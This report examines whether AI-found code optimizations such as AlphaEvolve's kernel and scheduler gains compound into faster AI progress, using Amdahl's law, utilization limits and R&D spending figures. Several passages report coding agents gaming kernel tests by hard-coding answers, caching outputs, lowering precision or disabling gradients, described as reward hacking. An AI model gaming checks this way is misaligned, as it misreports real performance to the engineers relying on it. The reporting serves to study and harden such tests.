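# Do AI-discovered optimizations compound into faster AI progress?

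## What would it mean for optimizations to compound?

Time on specialized chips is one of the biggest costs of building and operating AI systems, so engineers have always tried to get the same result from fewer chip-hours. In the last few years, they have started using AI systems to help. A language model (a system that learns from text and code to write more of both) drafts a faster version of a program, an automatic test checks the draft, and engineers put it into service. Sometimes the program is part of the software that trains language models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that Google's coding agent of the same name, which runs on the company's Gemini models, sped up part of Gemini's own training in this way.

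An optimization *compounds* only if it speeds up the discovery of further optimizations. A 1% saving on a training bill may start such a process, in which better AI finds better code, which in turn yields better AI. But it may also only lower the bill, because a lot has to happen before one saving leads to the next.

### What the optimizations speed up

*Compute* means processing capacity, or the number of arithmetic operations a task uses. A *training run* is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers try out ideas in many smaller runs, then do a final run to produce the model they release. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce output, either for customers or for the developer's own researchers.

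Training and inference both consist largely of a few operations, mainly matrix multiplication, repeated a huge number of times. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one such operation on an AI chip. A big matrix does not fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts it into tiles and works through them. Good kernels are fiddly to write because the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix, the chip's memory and the other operations running alongside. A poor choice gives the same result more slowly, because the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives.

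A *scheduler* assigns jobs to machines across a data center. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no other job fits and those processors are wasted. A scheduler that packs jobs better recovers some of that capacity without new chips.

### How an AI system finds a faster program

To use AlphaEvolve, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function, which runs any candidate program and returns a score. The system then repeats the following steps without human input. It draws some earlier programs and their scores from a database, puts them into a prompt, and asks the language model for an edit. It applies the edit, runs and scores the new program, and stores it if it looks promising, so that later prompts can draw on it. Easy tests come first, so that a faulty candidate fails before it uses much compute.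 The database also keeps a variety of programs, because a search that only edits the best one so far tends to get stuck. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes ranking methods that weigh a program's score against its difference from the others.

For the tile-size problem, the score was the kernel's running time on real chips. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of the shapes, and used the other half to check that the result held for shapes outside the search. For the scheduler, they used a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centers, then tested the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search.

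Measured speedups can be trusted only if the test is sound. Without supervision, language models can produce kernels that hard-code the expected answers or skip the computation, a problem that *LLM4LLM* (2026) describes in a standard kernel benchmark. Such kernels are very fast but useless. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), Shui, Ma and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu therefore put a fixed layer of checks around the models. A kernel counted only if it compiled, gave correct results and passed a standard timing. The researchers also found that kernels made with expert direction beat those the agents made alone.

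The need for a test also limits what the method can improve. Timing a kernel is quick, but finding out whether a new model design learns better can take a training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making inference faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures. This matters for compounding because the improvements that are easiest to automate may not be the ones that make the next AI system a better researcher.

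When Novikov and colleagues replaced AlphaEvolve's mix of models with a single small one, the search did worse. They also observed that the search improves as the underlying model improves. So better models find better optimizations, but how much those optimizations improve the models is still an open question.

### Three outcomes that look alike at first

Suppose an AI system finds a change that makes training 10% more efficient. The table shows three hypothetical scenarios from that point, with starting efficiency set to 100.

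| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Steady stream (10% every year) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 |
| Gains that arrive ever faster (10%, 15%, 20%, 25%) | 100 | 110 | 127 | 152 | 190 |

The rows are identical at the end of year 1. "AI improved the system that trains AI" is true in every row, and it stays true in the top row because efficiency never drops back to 100. The rows differ in the later rate of discovery. A one-time gain raises efficiency without changing that rate. In a steady stream, gains keep coming at the same rate. The rate increases only in the bottom row.

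A steady stream of optimizations is easy to mistake for compounding, partly because efficiency that grows 10% a year does "compound" in the everyday sense, like money at 10% interest. But the 10% may come entirely from outside the loop, from engineers who point the same tool at a new problem every few months. Each optimization is then a one-time gain, and the gains stop when the engineers stop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes much the same distinction: agents that optimize training and inference make their products more efficient, but not the research process that produces them.

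A year after the first results, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed a new batch of optimizations, including better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a circuit for the next generation of Google's AI chips, and less wasted writing in one of Google's databases. The list is decent evidence that AlphaEvolve keeps finding optimizations. It doesn't show whether the 2025 savings brought the 2026 ones any sooner, because a tool that had not benefited from its earlier savings could have produced the same list.

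### A saving that returns part of itself

A little arithmetic makes the question sharper. Say the first discovery is worth 1%. Thanks to it, the next model arrives slightly earlier or is slightly better, or researchers have slightly more compute for experiments, and this leads to further savings that nobody would otherwise have found. Let those be worth a fraction *q* of the first saving. They in turn lead to others worth *q* times as much again, and so on. The total is

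1% × (1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + …)

which, for any *q* below 1, approaches 1% / (1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.5 the successive savings are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total approaches 2%. Five passes already bring it to 1.94%. With *q* = 0.9 the limit is 10%, though the climb is slow and ten passes cover only about two-thirds of it. At exactly *q* = 1 every pass adds another 1%, indefinitely. Above 1 the savings grow from pass to pass: with *q* = 1.2 the total is about 26% after ten passes and 187% after twenty, and it has no limit until something changes *q*. (Nobody can save 187% of a bill, so the percentages are best read as gains in work done per unit of compute. Adding them up instead of multiplying is a simplification too, and a harmless one while they are small.)

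A *q* below 1 still speeds up progress, but only by a fixed factor. If engineers introduce a new 1% saving every quarter and *q* is 0.5, the loop eventually turns each 1% into 2%, so progress from this source settles at twice the pace it would otherwise have. This is a weak form of compounding, because each gain helps produce others but the process still depends on engineers to introduce new savings.

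*q* may also change from one pass to the next. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 with every pass. The savings grow at first, level off by the fourth pass, and then shrink, and the total never exceeds about 8.4%. Someone who measured only the first two or three passes would see acceleration and might predict that it would continue. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt" and attribute it to limits on how much can be improved. If kernels already run at half their maximum efficiency, they can at best double it, however good the AI that writes them. But *q* could also rise if better models take over parts of research that current models can't do. Much of the dispute about compounding is over how large *q* is now and whether it will rise or fall.

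The closest published measure to *q* is the "recursive reproduction number" in Burtsev (2026), *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. It resembles the number epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next; if it is below 1, they fade. In his simplest model, extra money, staff or chips speed up progress without moving the number across 1, so rapid progress is weak evidence that the number exceeds 1. Progress that looks ordinary is also weak evidence that the number is below 1, because a system just above 1 may speed up very gradually at first.

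How quickly the gains compound depends on how long each pass takes. Twenty passes take ten years if each needs six months, and less than five months if each needs a week. Novikov and colleagues (2025) put AlphaEvolve's loop at "on the order of months" and described the gains as moderate. The philosopher Toby Ord focuses on this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He shows that if a pass always takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by a fixed date, no matter how much each pass adds. It can still grow faster than any exponential.

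### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The idea that AI improvements could compound goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design an even better one and set off an "intelligence explosion". People now usually call this process *recursive self-improvement*, but they use the term for quite different things.

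The broadest definition counts any contribution AI makes to its own development. Ord deliberately uses the term this way, including cases where humans do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) sets a slightly stricter standard, requiring the system to take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version in later rounds. Broad definitions are a problem because they include almost everything. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, nearly any technology in history has contributed to its own improvement.

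Others reserve the term for full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and says "We are not there yet." *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as writing of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Most of this apparent disagreement is probably about what the term means rather than about the facts. OpenAI uses a separate phrase, "full RSI", for something it does not know how to achieve safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

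Another usage emphasizes feedback. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose distinction appears in *ReSI* (2026), calls self-improvement recursive when each new version is better at optimizing the versions after it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar criterion and adds that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that a system meets it.

Automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. A fully automated laboratory could keep slowing down if good ideas became scarce quickly enough, which is why Cunningham and colleagues think Good's explosion may not follow from his premise. Progress could also speed up while people continued to choose the research directions, which is roughly the future Anthropic considers most likely. Most current research is some way from either scenario. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and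 Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all concern improvement measured by a fixed, external test, usually with humans checking the outcome. AlphaEvolve's search for faster kernels fits that description.

From here on, this report uses *recursive self-improvement* broadly to mean AI improving the process that produces AI, whether or not humans are still involved or progress is speeding up. It uses *full automation* when humans are no longer involved, and *self-sustaining acceleration* when AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labor or physical compute. Showing self-sustaining acceleration takes much more evidence than a faster kernel.

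## How much of the total computing bill does an optimization touch?

AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1% because the kernel takes up a small part of a training run. The final training run is itself only a small part of what a developer spends on computing for research. A large speedup to one program can therefore barely reduce the total bill, unless the same code also speeds up experiments and inference.

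### What Google has reported

Novikov and colleagues announced these gains in May 2025, along with two others:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | Base of the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel | 23% faster on average | That kernel |
| The same change | 1% less time | Gemini's training |
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines | 0.7% of capacity recovered | All of Google's data centers |
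| A FlashAttention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster | That kernel, in one model |

These percentages can't be added up, because each has a different base. The 0.7% is the smallest percentage but probably the largest gain in absolute terms. It applies to Google's total computing capacity, so it saves more than a 1% cut in Gemini's training would, unless that training takes at least 70% of the total. It's hard to tell how much of the recovered capacity helps AI research, because the rule covers all kinds of jobs, including search, email and video as well as AI.

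FlashAttention is a fast method for computing *attention*, the operation that lets a language model relate each word in a text to the others. AlphaEvolve sped it up for a model that Google runs on GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use, whereas the Gemini kernel ran on Google's own TPU chips. AlphaEvolve also made the code around the attention kernel 15% faster. Google did not say how much the two changes reduced the cost of running the whole model.

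Outsiders can't check much of this. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, called the efficiency gains impressive but said he could not evaluate them in depth, partly because Google had published too little and partly because the work is outside his field. He also asked how much staff time and computing went into AlphaEvolve's results. Both have to be subtracted from the savings to find the net gain.

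Google has since reported more optimizations but no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google Cloud still cited the 23% and the 1% in a December 2025 post. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues reported cuts of 20% in wasted database writing and nearly 9% in the storage that software takes up. Customers got the biggest speedups. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, trained and ran models of the forces between atoms roughly four times as fast.

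Doubling the speed of the whole training run, unlike cutting its time by 1%, requires changes to code that took up at least half of the training time. Klarna's code was probably much less tuned than Gemini's to begin with, so its result is weak evidence of how much a leading AI developer could still gain.

### Working backwards from the 1%

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. Suppose a part takes a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast. The job then takes

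(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

of its original time, which is a saving of *p* × (1 − 1/*s*). This is *Amdahl's law*.

Google did not publish the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but Amdahl's law gives an estimate. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7% less time (1 − 1/1.23). If that saving shortened the whole run by 1%, the kernel took about 5.3% of the original run (1/18.7). If "23% faster" instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was about 4.3%.

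So even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened the run by only about 5%. Each speedup also leaves less time for the next one to save. The kernel originally took 5.3 of every 100 hours of training, and the first speedup brought that down to 4.3. The same proportional speedup again would bring it to 3.5, saving 0.8 hours instead of 1.

The 5.3% is a rough estimate, but the true share is unlikely to be close to 50%. Google may have rounded the 1% from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the share between 2.7% and 8%. The 23% is an average, and the matrix shapes Gemini uses most may have gained more or less. Chips also do several things at once, so a faster kernel saves no time if the chip then has to wait for data from its neighbors.

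Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, yet this kernel's share is only 5%. This is probably because it is one of several kernels that do such multiplications, and other code, much of it generated by a compiler, handles the rest.

### Final runs are a small part of the research bill

Besides running small experiments, developers use chips to generate training data with existing models and to train models they never release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the R&D spending went to the final training runs of released models.

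GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that $500 million. Epoch AI estimated that the model's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $390 million. The R&D total comes from press reports on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. It also depends on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

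Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the share drops to about 12%, which Denain and Wu consider too low because they could not also subtract the model's research costs from the total.

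The figures cover only three companies and end in 2025. Still, the final runs come to less than a quarter in all three cases, even though OpenAI spent over twenty times as much as either of the others. A developer at the frontier may well spend the smallest share on final runs, since it has to find out for itself which ideas work, while those behind it can copy. Denain and Wu consider that plausible but found the evidence inconclusive.

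Google has not published a breakdown of its computing spending, so the table uses OpenAI's 2024 spending as an illustration. It shows how much a 1% saving would be worth, depending on how much of the computing the saving applies to.

| The 1% saving applies to | Spending | Saved | Share of all $6.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | $0.48 billion | $4.8 million | 0.07% |
| All R&D compute | $5 billion | $50 million | 0.7% |
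| R&D compute and inference | $6.8 billion | $68 million | 1% |

The first two rows differ by a factor of ten, which matters more for compounding than the exact speed of the kernel. An optimization that speeds up only the final run saves the developer about 0.1% of its R&D compute, but one that also speeds up every experiment lets researchers run about 1% more experiments with the same chips.

### When a faster kernel also helps experiments and inference

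A kernel helps another job only if that job performs the same operation on the same type of chip with matrices of a shape the kernel handles well. Many experiments are small copies of a final run, so they meet the first two conditions. But their matrices are smaller, so a kernel tuned only for the final run might not speed them up much.

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule has an advantage here because it chooses a tile size for whatever shape it is given. The usual alternative, an automatic search for the best tile size, interrupts researchers because they have to repeat the search whenever they change a shape. The rule was tested on shapes from the kernel's users, some of whom were probably running experiments.

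Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs. Denain and Wu list waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging as causes. These lower *utilization*, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes to useful model computation. A faster kernel doesn't recover the lost time. If chips sit idle for 40% of the hours a developer pays for, a change that saves 1% of busy time saves only 0.6% of the bill.

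Inference is less similar to training. A model generates its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the matrices are often long and thin, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. A tile size that suits training may work poorly for inference. Some training kernels, such as those that calculate how to adjust the parameters, are not used in inference.

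But faster inference can make training cheaper. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take up most of the computing in this stage. Generating training data with an existing model is inference too. A gain like the one on FlashAttention could therefore lower R&D costs as well as the cost of serving customers, provided the developer uses the same chips and a similar model for both.

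For a saving like Gemini's, 0.1% of R&D compute is too pessimistic if the kernel is in general use, and 1% is probably too optimistic. A few tenths of a percent seems a fair guess. Nobody outside the companies can estimate it much better at present. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns in the subject is how R&D spending is split between staff, data, experiment compute and inference.

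### Speedups that disappear in a full training run

All of this assumes that the kernel is as fast in real use as it was in the test. Measurements taken after Google introduced its scheduling rule matched the simulator, but many AI-written kernels are slower in real use than in testing.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 kernel-writing tasks. In each task, the agents received a standard implementation of an operation, such as attention or normalization (which keeps a model's internal numbers in a stable range), and had to write a faster one. They could see only how fast their kernel ran on its own. The researchers then used each kernel in training a full model and measured how much data the training processed per second. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster on its own but training was no faster, or failed.

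Some of these kernels had defects. An agent can make a kernel faster by fitting it to a narrow set of shapes, by lowering the numerical precision of the whole program, or by switching off the calculation of gradients, which training uses to adjust the parameters. Zhao and colleagues count all the failures as *reward hacking*, raising a measured score without achieving the goal behind it.

That label is too harsh for part of the 73.8%, because Amdahl's law alone would produce many such cases. A working kernel that runs 1.2 times as fast but handles only 1% of the training time shortens training by 0.17%, which ordinary variation between runs can easily hide. But whether the kernel is defective or just unimportant, a speedup that nobody can detect in training saves too little money to fund much research.

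The agents' success rate on the isolated test was 26.4 percentage points higher than their success rate in training after 10 search steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents found most of the real improvements early and then increasingly found ways to exploit the test. Asking an agent to look for such exploits in its own search reduced the failure rate from 78.5% to about 60% in two settings, but brought no improvement in two others.

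A later experiment by the same company, Weco AI, gives a somewhat better picture. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* inserted kernels into the training of three kinds of model, one for text and two for images. It counted a kernel as a failure if it was at least 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. The original agent failed in 55% of cases, and an improved version running on the same language model failed in 32%. This drop shows that better agents can write kernels that hold up more often in training, even when nobody selects them for it. The two experiments define failure differently, so neither rate is directly comparable to the earlier 73.8%.

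The largest reported speedups are the most suspect. In some early runs in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), kernels were measured at more than 1,000 times the speed of the original. These kernels had stored their output from the first call and returned it on later calls. They passed the correctness check because the test kept using the same input. The researchers then tightened the test's rules, including by timing a kernel's first run separately from runs that reuse stored results.

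### Optimizing one part after another

Speeding up one kernel may save only a small part of the computing bill, but speeding up many can add up to a large saving. If a training run consists of twenty parts that each take 5% of the time, making one of them 1.23 times as fast saves 0.9% of the total. Doing the same for ten saves 9.3%, and for all twenty 18.7%, the same percentage saved on each part's own time. Optimizing that many kernels is much more practical if an AI system needs only days for each. Novikov and colleagues (2025) wrote that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimizing a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This also frees engineers for other work, a benefit that the computing bill doesn't include.

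Repeated optimizations help less when some parts of the work don't get faster. Suppose kernels take 80 of every 100 computing hours, and the other 20 go to waiting for data from other chips, saving copies of the model and restarting after failures. The table shows what happens if AI keeps doubling the speed of every kernel while the other 20 hours stay the same.

| Speed of the kernels | Hours in kernels | Other hours | Total | Overall speedup | Share of the other hours |
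|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1× | 20% |
| 2× | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.7× | 33% |
| 4× | 20 | 20 | 40 | 2.5× | 50% |
| 8× | 10 | 20 | 30 | 3.3× | 67% |
| 16× | 5 | 20 | 25 | 4× | 80% |

If kernels take 80 hours of a 100-hour run, doubling their speed saves 40 hours, but the fourth doubling saves only 5. By then, the kernels' share of the run time has fallen from 80% to 20%. Faster kernels can never make the whole run more than five times as fast, because the other work still takes 20 hours.

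Engineers would not keep optimizing kernels for that long. By the fourth row, halving the other 20 hours would save a third of the run, so they (or their AI agents) would work on those instead. Amdahl's law sets a permanent limit only if some part can't get any faster. Otherwise, it is mostly useful for deciding what to work on next, and the next part may be harder to improve or test than the last.

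Some changes reduce nearly all of the computing bill. If a new training method reaches the same performance in 10% fewer steps, it saves 10% on every kernel and on most of the waiting time. That is about ten times what AlphaEvolve's tiling rule saved for Gemini. But such methods are expensive to test, so the discoveries that are cheapest to automate tend to affect the smallest shares of the bill.

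The same arithmetic applies to researchers' time. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project finishes at most twice as fast. OpenAI reports that its researchers' coding and experiments are speeding up, but it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of their effort and become the new bottlenecks. It says compute is also a limit, and may matter more as the others ease.

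## How much speed is left in the hardware?

Every chip has a maximum arithmetic rate, and better code can only bring a training run closer to it. Recent large runs reach between a tenth and a little under half of that maximum. Better code could therefore make training on the same chips perhaps two to nine times as fast, but no faster. But developers can also raise the maximum or change the model so that it needs less arithmetic.

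### What utilization measures

The standard measure of utilization is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the multiplications and additions that make up nearly all of a model's work.) *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as

utilization = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) / peak operations per second

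Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), two of these are the multiplication and addition that produce the model's output, and the other four compute how to adjust the parameter. So a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 600 billion operations per token. NVIDIA's H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which limits it to about 1,650 tokens per second. If it processes 660, its utilization is 40%.

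The formula counts only the operations the model needs. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which keeps the chip busy without speeding up training. For a run on 256 chips, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives both 26% and 33%, apparently because only the higher figure includes the repeated work. Figures from different developers are therefore only roughly comparable.

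### Why chips wait

Chips lose time partly because they exchange data. Developers spread a large model over many chips, which combine their results at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts this overhead at 10–15% with 64 chips, and it tends to grow as the cluster gets larger. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), doubling the number of chips from 6,144 to 12,288 while keeping the work per step the same cut each chip's throughput by 8%.

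Chips also lose time waiting for data. If each chip holds a few of the model's layers, data passes from one chip to the next, so the last chip is idle when a batch starts and the first is idle near its end. With four stages, this idle time comes to roughly 15–25%.

Failures also reduce speed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to chips silently returning wrong numbers. Runs need time to return to full speed after an interruption. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21% for steady running and 18% when these warm-up periods are included.

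A faster kernel recovers none of this time. It helps with a different kind of waiting, inside a single chip, where the arithmetic units can't start until data arrives from memory. Engineers analyze this with the *roofline model*, which gives the shortest time an operation can take:

minimum time = the larger of (operations / peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, which is about 295 operations per byte. If a kernel does fewer than 295 operations for each byte it reads, memory bandwidth limits its speed and the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

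Training easily passes this threshold in its big matrix multiplications because it processes thousands of tokens together and uses each parameter for all of them. Generating an answer one token at a time falls below it because the chip must read every parameter for each new token and uses each one for only two operations. At 16-bit precision, a parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte read. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the reading takes 4.8 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds, so even a perfect kernel could generate at most about 210 tokens per second, at a utilization of 0.3%.

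Serving many users at once raises utilization, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token. With 100 users, utilization could in principle reach about 34%. In practice it is lower, because the chip also has to read stored data about each user's text, which it can't reuse for other users. A kernel that moves less data can help a lot here, while one that only speeds up the arithmetic helps little.

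### What developers report

In 2024, Meta reported 38–43% utilization for the largest Llama 3 model. More recent published figures are mostly lower. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% and a peak of 31% for a run on up to 512 chips, and 8% for a later stage of training on 64 chips. Beam's figure of 21% is from November 2026.

*XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* (The Information, 2026) reports that a leaked internal memo put utilization at Elon Musk's company xAI at around 11%, with some 500,000 chips. A researcher at a rival called that appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors have trouble getting past 40%. The article also says that chip use falls while researchers study their results and decide what to run next. If the 11% includes these periods, part of the shortfall is unrelated to code.

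For inference, developers usually publish tokens per second instead of utilization. That makes sense, since low utilization may just reflect the memory limit, but it means outsiders can't tell how much faster the hardware could run.

### How far perfect code could go

If a run uses 40% of a chip's peak rate, perfect code could make it at most 2.5 times as fast (1 / 0.4). Ordinary research would match that gain in ten months if *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, triples every year. That rate is one of several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect.

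| Utilization now | Largest possible speedup | Equivalent progress, if efficiency triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9.1× | 24 months |
| 21% | 4.8× | 17 months |
| 30% | 3.3× | 13 months |
| 40% | 2.5× | 10 months |
| 50% | 2× | 8 months |

Algorithmic efficiency is measured by the number of operations a task takes, regardless of how fast the chip performs them, so gains in efficiency and chip utilization multiply. A developer who went from 40% to 100% of a chip's peak speed in a year when efficiency also tripled would get 7.5 times as much from each chip. Utilization couldn't rise any further the next year, so another tripling of efficiency would only triple the output.

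The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe result from this kind of limit. They contrast kernels with other algorithms, which have improved by orders of magnitude and may well continue to do so.

The hardware limit leaves room for many more savings of the size Google has reported. Starting from 40% utilization, it would take about 91 successive savings of 1% to reach 100%. At one per quarter, that would take more than twenty years. We therefore can't infer much from the limit about whether AI systems will keep finding savings like AlphaEvolve's. But the limit does rule out a long series of doublings from kernels alone, because the first doubling would already take a run from 40% to 80%.

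Real runs will also stop well short of 100% of the available speed, since better kernels can't prevent failures or make networks faster. A very large reported speedup usually indicates that the original code was inefficient. For example, the 52-fold speedup that Anthropic reports on a test of training code is possible only if the original code used less than 2% of the available speed or did unnecessary operations.

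### An AI system that tunes training runs

InfraRSI, a system released in November 2026, tries to raise the utilization of a whole training run instead of speeding up one kernel. The user specifies what must stay the same, including the model, the data, the amount of text per step and the permitted number formats. A language model proposes changes to the launch settings and the source code, and the system tests them on real chips. After each trial, it updates two statistical models, one for speed and one for memory use, which guide the choice of the next trial. At the end, it reruns the best version and the original back to back.

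The memory predictions matter because some of the best settings crash the job when tried alone. On one job, the system kept intermediate results instead of recalculating them, but this needed 18 gigabytes more memory than the chips had. When it combined this change with another that freed 14 gigabytes and with new attention code, the job ran 2.75 times as fast.

| Model | Chips | Utilization before | Utilization after | Speedup |
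|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 H100 | 25.3% | 43.8% | 1.73× |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 8 H200 | 6.4% | 17.6% | 2.75× |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 H200 | 29.3% | 45.4% | 1.55× |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 16 H100 | 8.7% | 13.2% | 1.51× |
| Average | | 17.4% | 30.0% | 1.83× |

The average speedup is a geometric mean, the usual choice for ratios. The best of three rival methods reached 1.37×. The searches also took little compute. In further tests on the smallest model, each used six to seven chip-hours, or less than an hour on the eight chips.

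The language model was bad at predicting which changes would help, and its estimates correlated negatively with the measured speedups. On the Gemma job, it predicted a 2% gain from a compiler setting that gave 55%. The system did well because it measured everything, so a smarter language model might not improve the results as much as one would expect.

These jobs may not resemble what a frontier developer runs. The Qwen models in the first and third rows of the table ended at 44–45%, slightly above what Meta's engineers reached in 2024 on a cluster about a thousand times as large. A developer already running at 40% would gain only about 13% by reaching 45%. In that case, InfraRSI would mostly automate tuning that a well-staffed team has already done.

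But the figures from xAI, Beam and EngGPT2 show that real runs can also start from a utilization of 11% or 21%. Experiments may have even more room for speedups. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports a utilization of only 12% for a model with 160 million parameters, the smallest in its family, and many research experiments use small models. Experiments take up much more of the research budget than final runs, so a tool that reliably made experiments 1.5 times as fast would strengthen a feedback loop more than AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini.

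It is less clear whether the method would work on a very large run. All four jobs used one or two machines, where networks and failures cause little trouble. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of a run on 504 chips, describes a storage bottleneck that appeared only with about 60 machines and that tests on two to four machines could not have predicted. Each trial on a cluster of that size also costs far more.

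### Scoring kernels against the hardware limit

Most kernel tests report a speedup over some existing program, which reveals little about how much room is left. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, compare kernels with the limit of the chip instead. ("SOL" stands for speed of light, NVIDIA's term for that limit.) The NVIDIA team took 235 problems from 124 AI models and used the roofline formula to calculate the shortest possible time for each. If *L* is that limit, *B* the time of a baseline program and *T* the time of the new kernel, the score is

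1 / (1 + (*T* − *L*) / (*B* − *L*))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline is 100, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67.

A kernel's speedup over the standard program was a poor guide to how much faster it could still get. Across the benchmark, speedup had almost no correlation (0.10) with distance from the hardware limit, and some kernels that were ten times as fast as the standard program were still more than ten times slower than the chip allows. NVIDIA's own AI agents reached a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap to that limit. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that, by November 2026, averaged between 0.82 and 0.91 on three of the benchmark's four categories.

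*SOLAR* (2026), which presents the tool that calculates the limits, finds room for an average speedup of 10- to 36-fold, depending on the category. These averages are compatible with the 2.5-fold ceiling for a run at 40% utilization because they give every benchmark problem equal weight, however little training time the operation takes up. Only 4% of the problems are plain matrix multiplications, which take up much of the time in training and which engineers have tuned for years. A tenfold speedup of a minor operation barely shortens the run. A kernel limited by memory bandwidth can also score a perfect 1 while the arithmetic units sit mostly idle, so a run in which every kernel scored 1 would still fall short of 100% utilization.

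Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions for cheating, most commonly for using shorter, less precise numbers than the problem called for. In training, however, using such numbers is legitimate if the model still learns as well, and it is one of the main ways to get past the ceiling.

### Raising the ceiling

Chips calculate faster when numbers use fewer bits. On NVIDIA's GB300, the peak rate with 4-bit numbers is three times the rate with 8-bit numbers, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The gain in a real training run is smaller, because only part of the work speeds up. When InfraRSI's developers trained the same model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which doubles the peak rate, training became 58% faster on NVIDIA's H20 chip but only 30% faster on the H200. The H200 does arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the H20, so arithmetic was less of a bottleneck.

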